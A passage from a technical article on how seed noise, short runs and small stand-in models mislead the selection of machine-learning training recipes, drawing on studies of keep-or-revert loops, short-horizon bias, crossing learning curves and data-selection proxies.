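| 0.02 | 0.044 | 0.5 | 0.022 |
| 0.04 | 0.069 | 0.8 | 0.055 |

The apparent leads in the first two rows are almost the same, so the size of the winning margin alone is a poor guide to how much of it is real. To estimate the real variance, a team can repeat one recipe with several seeds to estimate *σ*<sub>noise</sub>, then subtract its square from the variance of all the scores.

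If every candidate has the same amount of noise, shrinkage doesn't change their order, and the candidate with the best score is still the best choice. If the noise differs between candidates, the order can change. For example, a lead of 0.05 with *h* = 0.2 shrinks to 0.010, while a lead of 0.03 with *h* = 0.5 shrinks to 0.015.

Hu and Tang tested how well this works when language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of an instruction for a task such as classifying questions or solving school maths problems. They scored every version on a small selection set and on 600 other questions, which gave a much better estimate of its true value. With 16 questions in the selection set, between 1 and 51 percent of the winner's measured lead over the average version was real, depending on the model and task.

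The formula predicted these shares with an average error of 6 percentage points. When the researchers estimated *h* from the loop's data and used it to shrink the winners' leads, the average lead was within 0.6 points of the correct value. Without shrinkage, the average lead was 5.0 points too high at 16 questions. The normal model was somewhat too optimistic because a few rewrites were disastrous. Such failures increase the variance of the true values, which raises *h* without making it easier to tell the good versions apart. A search over training recipes could have the same problem if it includes recipes that diverge.

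The bias can become large over a whole search. When the search reused the same 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These experiments changed only the instructions and trained no weights, so the noise came from the test questions, not from training seeds.

### What a keep-or-revert loop accepts by luck

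In a keep-or-revert loop, the noise in the current version's score matters too. The loop can compare a change that has no effect with either a new run of the baseline each time or the best score recorded so far.

If the loop re-runs the baseline each time, the scores for a useless change and for the baseline come from the same distribution, so either is equally likely to be better. The loop therefore keeps half of all useless changes, however small the noise is. Reducing the noise makes the false gains smaller but no less frequent, unless the loop also requires a minimum improvement.

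When the loop compares each change with a stored best score, it accepts a useless change only if that change beats every earlier run. Suppose the loop has run the baseline once and then tried *r* useless changes. The next useless change brings the total to *r* + 2 runs, each equally likely to be the best, so the chance of a false acceptance is 1/(*r* + 2), as Zanolini and Le point out. Over 100 useless changes, the expected number of false acceptances is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101, or about 4.2. It would be 50 if the loop reran the baseline for each comparison.

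Both results assume that the noise in every run is independent and identically distributed. They do not require it to be normal.

The stored score is harder to beat because it is itself a lucky result. After 100 useless changes, it is the best of 101 runs and about 2.5*σ* better than the code behind it deserves. The next change has to overcome that luck even if it is a real improvement. Under normal noise, the chances of keeping it are:

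| True effect of the next change | Baseline re-run | Stored best of 101 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1*σ* worse | 24% | 0.05% |
| None | 50% | 1% |
| 1*σ* better | 76% | 8% |
| 2*σ* better | 92% | 32% |

The stored record prevents most false acceptances but causes many false rejections. The search appears to have run out of good methods, but it may be rejecting them. Re-running the current best version a few times would show whether its record score was luck.

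Re-running the baseline has the opposite weakness, because the loop also accepts small harmful changes. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes and each makes the model worse by 0.1*σ*. The loop keeps about 47 of them. If their effects add up, the model becomes 4.7*σ* worse, while the log records 47 improvements with a combined measured gain of more than 50*σ*. Hu and Tang prove that this kind of decline occurs whenever all proposals are equally harmful and the loop draws new test questions for each round.

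Harmful proposals were common in Hu and Tang's experiments. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4 to 39 percent of further rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. The loops reused the same questions, so the current version carried its earlier luck into later comparisons. Hu and Tang call the possible result lock-in. Consistent with this explanation, changes that replaced an already selected version overstated their gains less than the model for new questions predicted. With 16 questions, for example, they overstated their gains by 5.2 points instead of the predicted 9.7.

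It is unclear whether lock-in made the search miss real improvements. About 14 percent of late rewrites seemed better than the current version, but by less than 1.8 points, which is about the error of the 600-question test. Drawing new questions each round did not improve the final result in the one setting where it was tried. The loss would be larger in a search that still had many good changes to find.

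Unless the kept changes are checked, later experiments build on false improvements too. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the logs of AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16 percent of the results the agents took for improvements had beaten the best result so far, yet later experiments built on 91 percent of them. For agents designing computer hardware, the figures were 29 and 52 percent. Noise is only one possible cause of these errors, since agents can also misread a clear result. Statistical tests can limit false acceptance. In one experiment in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a loop without such a test accepted six false improvements over ten runs, while the loop with the test accepted none.

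### Measured noise in five-minute runs

Zanolini and Le measured the noise in a loop of this kind to learn how to pay people fairly in open research contests. They ran a version of Karpathy's *autoresearch* for Apple computers on a Mac mini. It trains a model with 50 million weights for about 20 steps in five minutes, which is very little training even for a model this size.

Zanolini and Le tried all eight combinations of three changes, which were halving the batch size, doubling one of the learning rates, and halving the model's depth setting, which also makes the model narrower. They ran the unchanged recipe with five seeds and the other seven with three each, for a total of 26 runs. The standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, pooled over all eight recipes, was 0.038 bits per byte, which they write as 38 mbpb (thousandths of a bit per byte).

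Some effects were much larger than the noise. Halving the depth setting improved the score by 0.353, about nine times the standard deviation, and halving the batch size improved it by 0.121, about three times the standard deviation. One run of each version would usually be enough to detect changes of that size. Doubling the learning rate made a difference of −0.002, with a 95 percent interval from −0.017 to 0.013, so it is unclear from these runs whether it helped or hurt.

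They then tested a change that could not help, renaming one variable in the training code from `t_start` to `t_begin`. They trained the renamed version twenty times and compared each run with a run of the original code. The renamed version scored better, and so would have been accepted, 8 times out of 20. The 95 percent interval for the acceptance rate is 19 to 64 percent, which includes the expected 50 percent. The measured gains from the eight acceptances total 0.085 bits per byte, about 70 percent of the gain from halving the batch size. At $100 per thousandth of a bit, the contest would have paid $8,480 for them.

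The rename did much worse against a stored record, the best of five earlier runs of the original code. Only one of the twenty runs beat it. The expected number was about three, or one in six, but all twenty runs were compared with the same record, so the result depended heavily on how lucky that record was.

The assumption of identical noise failed in a later set of 40 runs, with ten seeds per recipe. The standard deviation was 0.011 for the unchanged recipe, 0.035 with half the batch size, 0.045 with half the depth setting and 0.112 with both changes. The recipe with both changes was about ten times as noisy as the baseline. Its real advantage was large enough to show despite the noise, but that much noise would make a useless change much more likely to pass.

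If noise is normally distributed and the loop requires a gain of at least 0.03 over a re-run baseline, a useless change with the same noise as the baseline passes about 3 percent of the time. If the change raises the noise to 0.112, it passes about 39 percent of the time. A margin based only on repeated baseline runs can therefore be much too small for the candidates. Zanolini and Le ran into this problem when testing whether the batch and depth changes helped each other. They had predicted that ten seeds per recipe would be enough to tell, but the standard error was 3.6 times the value expected from the unchanged recipe's noise, and the result was inconclusive.

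All of these runs used one small model on one machine, and Zanolini and Le did not test whether longer training is less noisy. They cite a larger study, Mengye Ren's *Outerloop* (November 2026), in which Ren ran a benchmark's unchanged code 693 times. The benchmark is modelled on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Its acceptance floor is 64 training steps, which presumably means that a change must save at least that many. Ren estimates that, with one seed per test, about one useless change in seven would still receive credit.

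A false acceptance rate of one in seven is much better than one in two, but an agent that tested 100 useless changes would still get credit for about 14. If the noise is normally distributed, a floor with this error rate is only about 1.07 standard deviations of the comparison's noise. Cutting false acceptances to one in a hundred with a single seed would require a floor of about 140 steps, which would make the benchmark miss more of the smaller real improvements.

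### When a new seed reverses the result

Noise can also change which of two established methods looks better. Xu and colleagues compared two ways for a language model to learn from its own answers. In the first, called STaR, the model trains on those of its solutions whose final answers match the answer key. In the second, which needs no answer key, the model solves each problem eight times and trains on the solutions that reach the most common answer.

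The researchers applied both methods to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and counted how many problems it lost the ability to solve for each one it gained. A ratio above 1 means that it lost more than it gained. They then repeated the comparison with two more seeds, on a matched set of 175 problems:

| Seed | Problems lost per problem gained, STaR | Problems lost per problem gained, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
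| First | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.74 | 1.53 |
| Third | 0.45 | 1.33 |

Majority voting appeared to do less damage than STaR with the first seed, but considerably more with the other two. It raised the model's accuracy by 4.0 points with the first seed and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with the others, while STaR raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points with all three. A selector with one run per method would have chosen either one, depending on the seed. Xu and colleagues spent $282 on the extra runs needed to find this out.

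A significance test on the first seed's results found no clear difference between the methods (*p* = 0.41), so a careful reader would not have declared a winner. Combining the results of the other two seeds gave *p* = 0.0076 in favour of STaR. Xu and colleagues do not rely on this figure, because such a test treats every problem as separate evidence even though all the problems in a run share one training seed. More test problems would make the *p*-value smaller without showing how another training run would turn out. The ±3.4 points in the Greek experiment also don't account for differences between training runs.

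The researchers saw the same instability on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Across three seeds, majority voting changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. The average is 0.8 points with a standard deviation of 2.4, so these runs cannot show whether the method helps. Training on solutions from a stronger model raised accuracy by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points, and any one of those runs would have been enough to prefer it.

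## When early leaders are overtaken

Even with all the noise averaged out, short runs lead to the wrong choice if the best candidate's learning curve passes the leader's only after the runs end.

### A crossing without noise

Take two new candidates. After *t* units of training, A has a loss of 3.00 + 1.0/√*t* and B has a loss of 2.90 + 1.3/√*t*. The curves meet when B's extra 0.3/√*t* equals its final advantage of 0.10, which happens at *t* = 9:

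| Training (*t*) | Loss of A | Loss of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.20 | A by 0.20 |
| 4 | 3.50 | 3.55 | A by 0.05 |
| 9 | 3.33 | 3.33 | Tie |
| 36 | 3.17 | 3.12 | B by 0.05 |
| 100 | 3.10 | 3.03 | B by 0.07 |
| No limit | 3.00 | 2.90 | B by 0.10 |

A program that compares the candidates at *t* = 1 selects A. The error from stopping early, *e*, is then 1.0 for A and 1.3 for B, and the difference of 0.3 is three times B's real lead.

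Now suppose each score also has seed noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. With one run per candidate, B has the lower loss about 8 percent of the time, so the program sometimes makes the right choice by luck. With four seeds per candidate, this happens about 0.2 percent of the time.

The closer the final losses are, the later the curves cross. If B's final advantage were 0.05 and nothing else changed, the crossing would come at *t* = 36. With an advantage of 0.01, it would come at *t* = 900.

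### Why low learning rates look good early

A high learning rate moves the weights quickly, but it also makes them jump around their best values, because each batch of examples gives a slightly different estimate of the right direction. Lowering the rate shrinks these jumps and reduces the loss within a few steps, but it slows all later progress. Selection from short runs therefore favors low rates, which Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) call *short-horizon bias* in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*.

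They demonstrate it on a simplified problem, the noisy quadratic, for which they can calculate the average loss exactly. Each weight has a best value, and the loss rises with the square of the distance from it:

average loss = ½ Σ *h<sub>i</sub>* (*d<sub>i</sub>* + *σ<sub>i</sub>*²)

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is the average squared distance of weight *i* from its best value, *h<sub>i</sub>* is the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises with that distance, and *σ<sub>i</sub>*² is the variance of the noise between batches. In the simplest form of training, one step with learning rate *α* changes *d<sub>i</sub>* to

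(1 − *αh<sub>i</sub>*)² *d<sub>i</sub>* + (*αh<sub>i</sub>σ<sub>i</sub>*)²

The first term is the remaining part of the old distance, and the second is new error from the noise. A weight with high curvature soon gets close to its best value. The noise term then dominates, so a lower learning rate immediately reduces the error. A weight with low curvature approaches its best value slowly, and a lower rate slows it further.

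For example, take one weight with *h* = 1 and *σ*² = 1, and another with *h* = 0.001 and negligible noise. Training has been running at a rate of 0.5. Leaving out the part of the loss that no training can remove, the first weight has settled at a loss of 0.17, and the second still contributes 2.00. A tuning program can now keep the rate or cut it to 0.05:

| Further steps | Loss if the rate stays at 0.5 | Loss if the rate drops to 0.05 |
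|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| 50 | 2.07 | 2.00 |
| 90 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 1.82 |

Cutting the learning rate at the start gives a lower loss after 50 steps than keeping it high, but twice the loss after 1,000. The program could have benefited from both rates by keeping the high one for 1,000 steps and then cutting it. Another 50 steps at the low rate would have reduced the loss from 0.90 to 0.75.

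Wu and colleagues ran a larger version with 1,000 weights and 250 steps. A learning rate schedule optimized for the loss at the last step kept the rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it, and ended at a loss of 4.25. A greedy schedule, which at every step used the rate that would give the lowest loss one step later, ended at 63.86. This was worse than the best constant rate, which ended at 42.19.

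The bias occurs only when there is both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, the greedy schedule was as good as the optimized one. Wu and colleagues prove that, for the simplest form of training, the greedy schedule is also optimal if the curvature and the noise are the same in every direction. Most neural network training has noisy batches and very uneven curvature. Running more seeds would not remove the bias, because the losses in the calculation are already averages over the noise.

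The same thing happened with real networks. Wu and colleagues tuned the initial learning rate and how quickly it decayed for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, aiming for the lowest training loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. They then trained the network for 20,000 steps with each schedule. The schedule tuned for 100 steps ended with a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule tuned for 20,000. The schedules differed less in classification error, but the 100-step schedule still left the network severely undertrained.

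These experiments adjusted the learning rate by gradient descent instead of comparing a list of candidates, but the bias comes from the short-run score, so it can affect any program that selects by that score. Wu and colleagues noticed in early trials that poor tuning sometimes got stuck at settings that happened to work well. They warn that improving the tuning method in those cases would harm the trained network.

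### Decay, regularization and slow starts

Most long training runs lower the learning rate towards the end, which lowers the loss. A short run can be either the beginning of such a run or a complete small run with its own learning-rate decay. If it is only the beginning, the program scores the candidates before the decay, which puts those that would gain most from it at a disadvantage. In the two-weight example, if the program scores the high-rate candidate after 50 steps at the high rate and 50 at the low rate, its loss is 1.91. The candidate that used the low rate for all 100 steps has a loss of 1.99, so the program correctly chooses the high-rate candidate.

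In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) saw such reversals when comparing optimizers (the algorithms that compute each adjustment to the weights) on language models. The optimizers' loss curves could cross several times as the learning rate decayed, so they recommend comparing optimizers only at the end of training. They note that Kaddour and colleagues (2023) had seen the order of optimizers change during decay with older kinds of language model.

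The benefits of regularization can also appear late. It often slows learning at first, which is why Wistuba and colleagues wanted to be able to return to paused candidates. One common form, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Wen and colleagues show a case in which changing only the strength of weight decay made the loss fall faster at first but level off too early, so a keep-or-revert loop with short tests would have accepted the change.

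Other candidates start slowly because each of their steps takes more computation. With twice the batch size, the same computation allows only half as many adjustments to the model, but each is less noisy because it is based on more examples. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in reinforcement learning, where a language model attempts problems and training makes successful answers more likely. Small batches could look better early on, but large batches later overtook them. Raising the maximum length of the model's answers from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) also slowed early progress but led to a better final result.

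### How often a one-epoch cutoff is good enough

No single failure rate covers all these cases. Some studies measure how much final accuracy a search loses, some compare rankings, and some only show examples of curves that cross. The studies also test very different candidates, and the most reassuring results come from searches over very mixed sets.

Egele and colleagues tested early cutoffs on 17 datasets with small fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. For four datasets, where the task was to predict a number, they used existing learning curves. For each of the other 13, which were classification tasks, they trained 1,000 randomly drawn candidates, about 850 of which finished without a numerical failure. Every curve covered 100 epochs.

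Each simulated search drew 200 candidates at random. With the one-epoch cutoff, the program ranked them by their validation scores after one epoch, trained the best three for the full 100 epochs and returned the best of those. This takes 200 + 3 × 100 = 500 epochs, compared with 20,000 for training all 200 candidates in full. The researchers repeated each search ten times and used the same random sequences of candidates for every selection rule.

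Egele and colleagues measured the final model's error on test data relative to that of a constant prediction, either the average value or the most common class. A result of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than the constant. By this measure, the one-epoch cutoff usually lost little or nothing. They did find statistically significant differences in some cases, including four of the 17 classification datasets. On those four, the difference was large enough to detect over ten repetitions, but that does not mean the searches failed.

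The researchers also tried every cutoff from 1 to 100 epochs and compared the results with successive halving and two methods of learning-curve extrapolation, each at several settings. On 16 of the 17 datasets, the fixed cutoffs offered the widest range of trade-offs between error and training time. One extrapolation method saved almost no training on most datasets, apparently because its forecasts were too optimistic to rule candidates out.

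### Why poor candidates make selection look easy

Many of the candidates in these searches were useless. For the classification tasks, the learning rate could range from 0.00001 to 10, the network could have up to 20 layers, and all the initial weights could be zero, which prevents the units in a layer from learning different things. On one dataset, about a third of the candidates did worse than a constant prediction, and on three others about 80 percent did. If 160 of 200 candidates are useless and this is clear within an epoch, most of the benefit of short runs comes from eliminating them.

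The remaining task was not very demanding either. The program compared the top three candidates after full training, so it only had to get one good candidate into that group.

In an earlier study from the same project, *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Egelé, Guyon and colleagues (2023) plotted 1,000 learning curves for one dataset. They found that the good and bad candidates already formed distinct groups after one epoch. The order within the good group was still noisy, which is why their method trains several finalists. The order became fairly stable after about five epochs. They concluded that the field needed harder benchmarks, on which a one-epoch cutoff would fail.

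Rank agreement can hide this weakness. Suppose half of 200 candidates are good and half are bad, and the short runs separate the two groups perfectly but rank the candidates within each group at random. On average, Kendall's tau is then about 0.5 and Spearman's correlation is about 0.75.

When an AI agent edits a well-tuned recipe, most of its candidates are variants of something that already works, so there are fewer hopeless candidates to eliminate and more close contenders than in a random search. The length of the short run also needs care, because one epoch was 1 percent of the full run in these experiments but may be nearly all of it for a large language model, which is typically trained on most of its text only once.

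### Rank agreement in architecture search

Architecture search provided some of the first large collections of results for checking early rankings. NAS-Bench-101, released in 2019, contains 423,624 designs for an image-recognition network. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) describes how each design was trained for 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs, three times at each length, which comes to more than five million trained networks.

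A smaller successor covers 15,625 designs on three image datasets and records their scores after every epoch. *RANK-NOSH* (2021) uses these scores to compare the ranking at each epoch with the final one. The Spearman correlation reached 0.6 after a few epochs on all three datasets and then rose steadily. The paper treats this as evidence that a search can stop many designs early with little loss. That may be true for dropping the worst designs, but 0.6 is lower than the 0.75 that short runs would reach if they only separated the better half from the worse half and ordered each half at random.

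*NAS-Bench-201* (2020), which introduced the collection, reports a correlation of 0.91 between accuracy after 12 epochs and accuracy after full training on one of the datasets. The learning rate finished decaying by the end of those 12-epoch runs. The higher figure fits the idea that complete short runs are better predictors than the beginnings of long ones, but doesn't prove it, because the two figures may come from different training lengths and kinds of correlation.

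*NATS-Bench* (2020) found that rankings of designs on different datasets agreed far less when only the best designs were included. Rankings from short and long training runs probably also agree less among the best designs, because the differences between those designs are small and easy to reverse.

### When the short run uses less data

A search can also save time by training each candidate on a fraction of the data. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) collected learning curves, which show how error changes with the amount of training data, for 24 standard learning algorithms, plus some variants, on up to 265 datasets, mostly tables of numbers and categories. It classed a curve as ill-behaved if the error at some point rose significantly with more data, or if the improvements did not shrink steadily. About 14 percent of the curves were ill-behaved, almost twice the share in an earlier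 version of the collection.

This differs from the share of curves that cross. Candidates A and B at the start of this section have well-behaved curves that cross, and an ill-behaved curve can stay ahead of its rivals throughout.

Ill-behaved curves made up 1.5 percent of the curves for decision trees but 58 percent for one type of support vector machine, an algorithm that separates classes with a boundary. Linear discriminant analysis, another classical method, often had a temporary peak in its error when the number of training examples was about equal to the number of input features. A search that used a subset of that size would measure the method at its worst. Some peaks for neural networks occurred only because the software put the leftover examples into a very small final batch, which disrupted training at particular dataset sizes.

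Yan and colleagues measured how crossing curves affect selection by running successive halving on two groups of five algorithms. In the group whose curves rarely crossed, it almost always returned the best or second-best algorithm. In the group whose curves often crossed, it missed both about 80 percent of the time when the first comparison used only 16 training examples. Picking one of the five at random would miss both only 60 percent of the time, so relying on the earliest scores was worse than guessing. The results improved when the first comparison used 59 examples.

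The researchers chose the second group because its curves crossed often, so 80 percent is close to a worst case. They also used each algorithm's standard settings, and tuning those settings might have made some of the curves more regular.

### Close contenders in language-model training

The optimizer study by Wen and colleagues is a harder test for early selection because all the candidates were serious. It compared ten newer optimizers with AdamW, the usual choice for language models. The researchers mainly measured loss on held-out web text at the end of training, and used it to estimate how much more data AdamW would need to match each rival's loss. The best rivals were at most about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW, although several earlier papers had reported a factor of 2.

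The researchers tuned each optimizer separately and carefully. They changed one setting at a time and kept a new value only if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003. This resembles a keep-or-revert loop, except that every test was a complete training run. The tuning mattered because small mistakes could reverse the optimizers' order. For example, doubling the learning rate of the optimizer Soap from its best value was enough to erase its advantage over another optimizer, Mars.

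Rankings reversed in two ways. In the first, some optimizers that led at a checkpoint, a saved state from partway through a run, had fallen behind by the end of the same run. Early curves also tended to exaggerate the gaps between optimizers. Wen and colleagues give examples of these reversals but no count, so their results don't show what share of early comparisons would give the wrong order.

The second kind occurred even between complete runs, each with its own learning-rate decay. The best optimizer depended on how much data the model had seen:

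| Training tokens per weight | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 to 80 | Muon has the lowest loss |
| 160 | Soap and Kron overtake Muon |
| 320 | Soap beats Muon on models with 130 and 300 million weights |

A team planning to train on 160 tokens per weight could therefore run a complete test at an eighth of that length and still choose the wrong optimizer. Letting the learning rate decay at the end of a short run corrects for one cause of crossing curves, but it doesn't reveal advantages that only appear with more data. Wen and colleagues suspect that Soap and Kron benefit more from long training because these optimizers track the size of recent adjustments in different directions.

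The regret from such a mistake would be modest, because Muon, Soap and Kron all did better than AdamW on these models and their losses became similar after long training. If the team only wanted a clear improvement on AdamW, the short test would have found one.

### Forecasting which recipe will overtake

Khatri and colleagues tried to identify the eventual winners before they took the lead. Their measure was the pass rate on 1,000 maths problems held out from training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted this curve to the pass rate *R* after *C* hours of GPU time:

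*R*(*C*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the pass rate at the start, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling the recipe approaches. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the training time at which the recipe has made half its total gain, and *k* controls how sharply the curve rises. A recipe with a high ceiling and a late midpoint overtakes other recipes only later in training. Larger batches and longer answers fit this pattern.

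Separating speed from ceiling changed how the researchers judged recipes. In their initial recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other popular changes mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Their combined recipe, ScaleRL, had a higher ceiling than four established recipes.

For stable recipes, curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of 16,000-GPU-hour runs accurately predicted the later results. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. Three independent runs of ScaleRL gave a margin of error of about ±0.02 for the ceiling, so the method can't reliably separate recipes whose ceilings are closer than that. When the researchers removed one component of ScaleRL at a time, most versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly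 in speed.

The forecasts also depend on having enough of the curve. The fits left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the estimates less stable. A and B show why short curves are hard to extrapolate. If the exact form of both curves were known, their losses at *t* = 1 and *t* = 4 would be enough to calculate the final losses of 3.00 and 2.90, well before the crossing. But with independent noise of 0.10 in each measurement, the estimated final gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.32, three times the true gap of 0.10.

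A fitted curve also can't predict problems that have not yet affected the data it was fitted to. Some of the recipes became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. Runs with small batches stopped improving on other benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising, so even a perfect forecast of that pass rate would not have shown the problem.

The successful forecasts were for twice the training time, made after each recipe had run for thousands of GPU-hours. Predicting a ten-hour run from a five-minute test would mean extrapolating to 120 times the training time.

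## From small models to large ones

The other common way to reduce the compute a test needs is to train a smaller model. This introduces the stand-in error *m* in the formula for short-run scores, which is different from the error caused by stopping early. Even when small models complete their training, including the learning-rate decay, the recipe that works better for them can be the worse one for a large model.

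*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) explains that using small models to test changes for large ones assumes that a change to the training recipe has the same effect at both sizes, or an effect that varies predictably with size. Checking this assumption requires larger runs, because small runs can only show whether a change helps small models.

### Why an advantage can change with size

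The best learning rate usually falls as models grow. A search on a small model may accept a change because it keeps training stable at a high learning rate. That change may do nothing for a large model, which needs a low rate anyway.

Large models are also limited by different things. A small model's loss is high mainly because it has too few weights to capture the patterns in its data. A much larger model trained on the same data has enough weights but too little data. A widely used formula separates the two:

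loss = *L*<sub>0</sub> + *a*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *b*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many runs. Suppose the capacity term (the middle one) is 0.80 for a small model and 0.20 for a large one, and the data term (the last one) is 0.30 for both. A change that cuts the capacity term by a tenth lowers the small model's loss by 0.08 but the large model's by only 0.02. A change that cuts the data term by a fifth lowers both losses by 0.06. A test on the small model would select the first change, although the second lowers the large model's loss three times as much.

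Some training problems are mild in small models and serious in large ones. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain normalization layers that keep the numbers in the network within a reasonable range. The original design put these layers after each block's shortcut connection (post-norm), which made training delicate. Later designs put them before each block's computation (pre-norm). *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that pre-norm's advantage is greatest in deep models, so a test on a shallow one can easily miss it.

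Other methods need abilities that small models lack. A model that learns from its own correct solutions, as in STaR, has to solve some problems first. If it solves one in a thousand, a thousand attempts produce a single training example, and the method looks useless. König and colleagues note that researchers cannot study an ability in models too small to have it.

A method's advantage often shrinks as models grow, rather than reversing. Wen and colleagues found that the best optimizers' speed-up over AdamW fell from 1.4 times for models with 100 million weights to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion.

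### How often small models choose the right data

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how well results from small models predict which training text is best for a larger one. They compared 25 corpora, some of which were well-known collections of web text, such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Others were variants with code or Reddit posts removed, with stricter quality filters, or with two collections mixed in different proportions.

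For each corpus, the researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three seeds per size. The resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 H100 GPU hours to train. The planned training length was 100 tokens per weight, but below the largest size the second and third seeds stopped early to save compute. The researchers defined the true ranking of the corpora by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests, using the three largest models for each corpus.

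The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. Ranking the corpora by the results of models with 150 million weights puts about 80 percent of these pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A run's compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so at a fixed ratio of tokens to weights it grows with the square of the model's size. A run at 150 million weights therefore takes about 2 percent of the compute of a run at 1 billion.

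Ranking 80 percent of pairs correctly is only weak evidence that a method can choose the best corpus. A method that separated the better half of the corpora from the worse half, and guessed within each half, would get about 76 percent of pairs right. But some of the wrong pairs are probably near ties, and confusing two nearly equal corpora does little harm. Even at the largest size, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points of accuracy for some corpora, so the true order is uncertain.

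The compute needed for a good prediction depended heavily on the test. Predictions for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, were consistent with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the full-size models. Predictions for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were almost useless unless they came from partly trained full-size models.

How the small models were scored also made a large difference. Accuracy counts an answer as right only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. Suppose a better corpus raises the probability of the correct option from 5 to 15 percent, while a wrong option stays at 30. The average probability of the correct option rises, but accuracy doesn't change. With continuous scores like this, small models ordered more than 80 percent of pairs correctly on several tests, including the general-knowledge test MMLU and two programming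 tests, with 0.01 percent of the target's compute, about what a model with 10 million weights uses. The researchers still ranked the large models by accuracy.

On the programming tests, predictions based on small models' accuracy were little better than chance. Two maths tests remained unpredictable with either accuracy or the probability of the correct answer. As the small runs approached the target's compute, accuracy became a better predictor than probability. Magnusson and colleagues attribute these patterns partly to noise between random seeds. For many tests, using probabilities reduced this noise or increased the spread of scores between corpora.

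For choosing among these corpora, stopping a larger model early worked about as well as fully training a smaller one with the same compute.

### When identical settings mislead

Magnusson and colleagues used rules of thumb to set the learning rate and batch size for each model size, and kept them the same for every corpus. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue against comparing corpora at fixed settings, because the team that trains the large model will tune its settings for whichever corpus it receives. In their view, the data team should look for the corpus that gives the lowest loss when the settings are tuned for it.

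A small change in learning rate can reverse the result of the usual comparison. In one experiment, models with 125 million weights were trained on a web corpus called DCLM or on a version with more of the repeated text removed, using three seeds and two similar learning rates that practitioners might well choose. The original DCLM gave better validation loss and benchmark results at the lower rate, but the stricter version was better on both measures at the slightly higher rate.

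A single training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate *η*, the validation loss falls by approximately

*gη* − *cη*²

where *g* measures how well a step that fits the training text also fits the validation text, and *c* measures how much the loss curves upwards along that step. Take one corpus with *g* = 3 and *c* = 20, and another with *g* = 2 and *c* = 10:

| Learning rate | Fall in loss, first corpus | Fall in loss, second corpus |
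|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| 0.12 | 0.072 | 0.096 |
| Best for each corpus (0.075 and 0.10) | 0.113 | 0.100 |

The first corpus is better when each is trained on at its own best learning rate, but a test at 0.12 ranks the second higher. A test at 0.01 gives the correct ranking because *η*² is so small that the curvature has little effect.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose training the small models with very low learning rates, around 0.00001 to 0.000001, ten to a hundred times lower than usual. The one-step formula doesn't guarantee that this works. If *c* were 5 for the second corpus, its best possible fall would be 0.20, and the test at 0.01 would select the wrong corpus. The researchers prove that low rates give the right order, with high probability, for random-feature models, which are simplified networks that are easier to analyse. For language models, the evidence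 is experimental.

One study compared 23 data recipes in more than 20,000 training runs, using three families of models with 70 million to 1 billion weights and tuning the large models separately for each recipe. When the small models were trained at standard learning rates, the Spearman correlation between their ranking of the recipes and the tuned large models' ranking was below 0.75. At learning rates below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three small models.

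Wang and colleagues also measured how much worse the final model is when a team trains only the small model's top few recipes at full size and keeps the best. With standard learning rates and a short list, its loss could be more than 0.25 higher than with the best recipe overall. Low learning rates made this gap much smaller. This is stronger evidence about the top of the ranking than a correlation across all 23 recipes, although the recipes still differed widely. They included corpora with one type of text removed, and mixtures in which up to half the text came from a lower-quality source.

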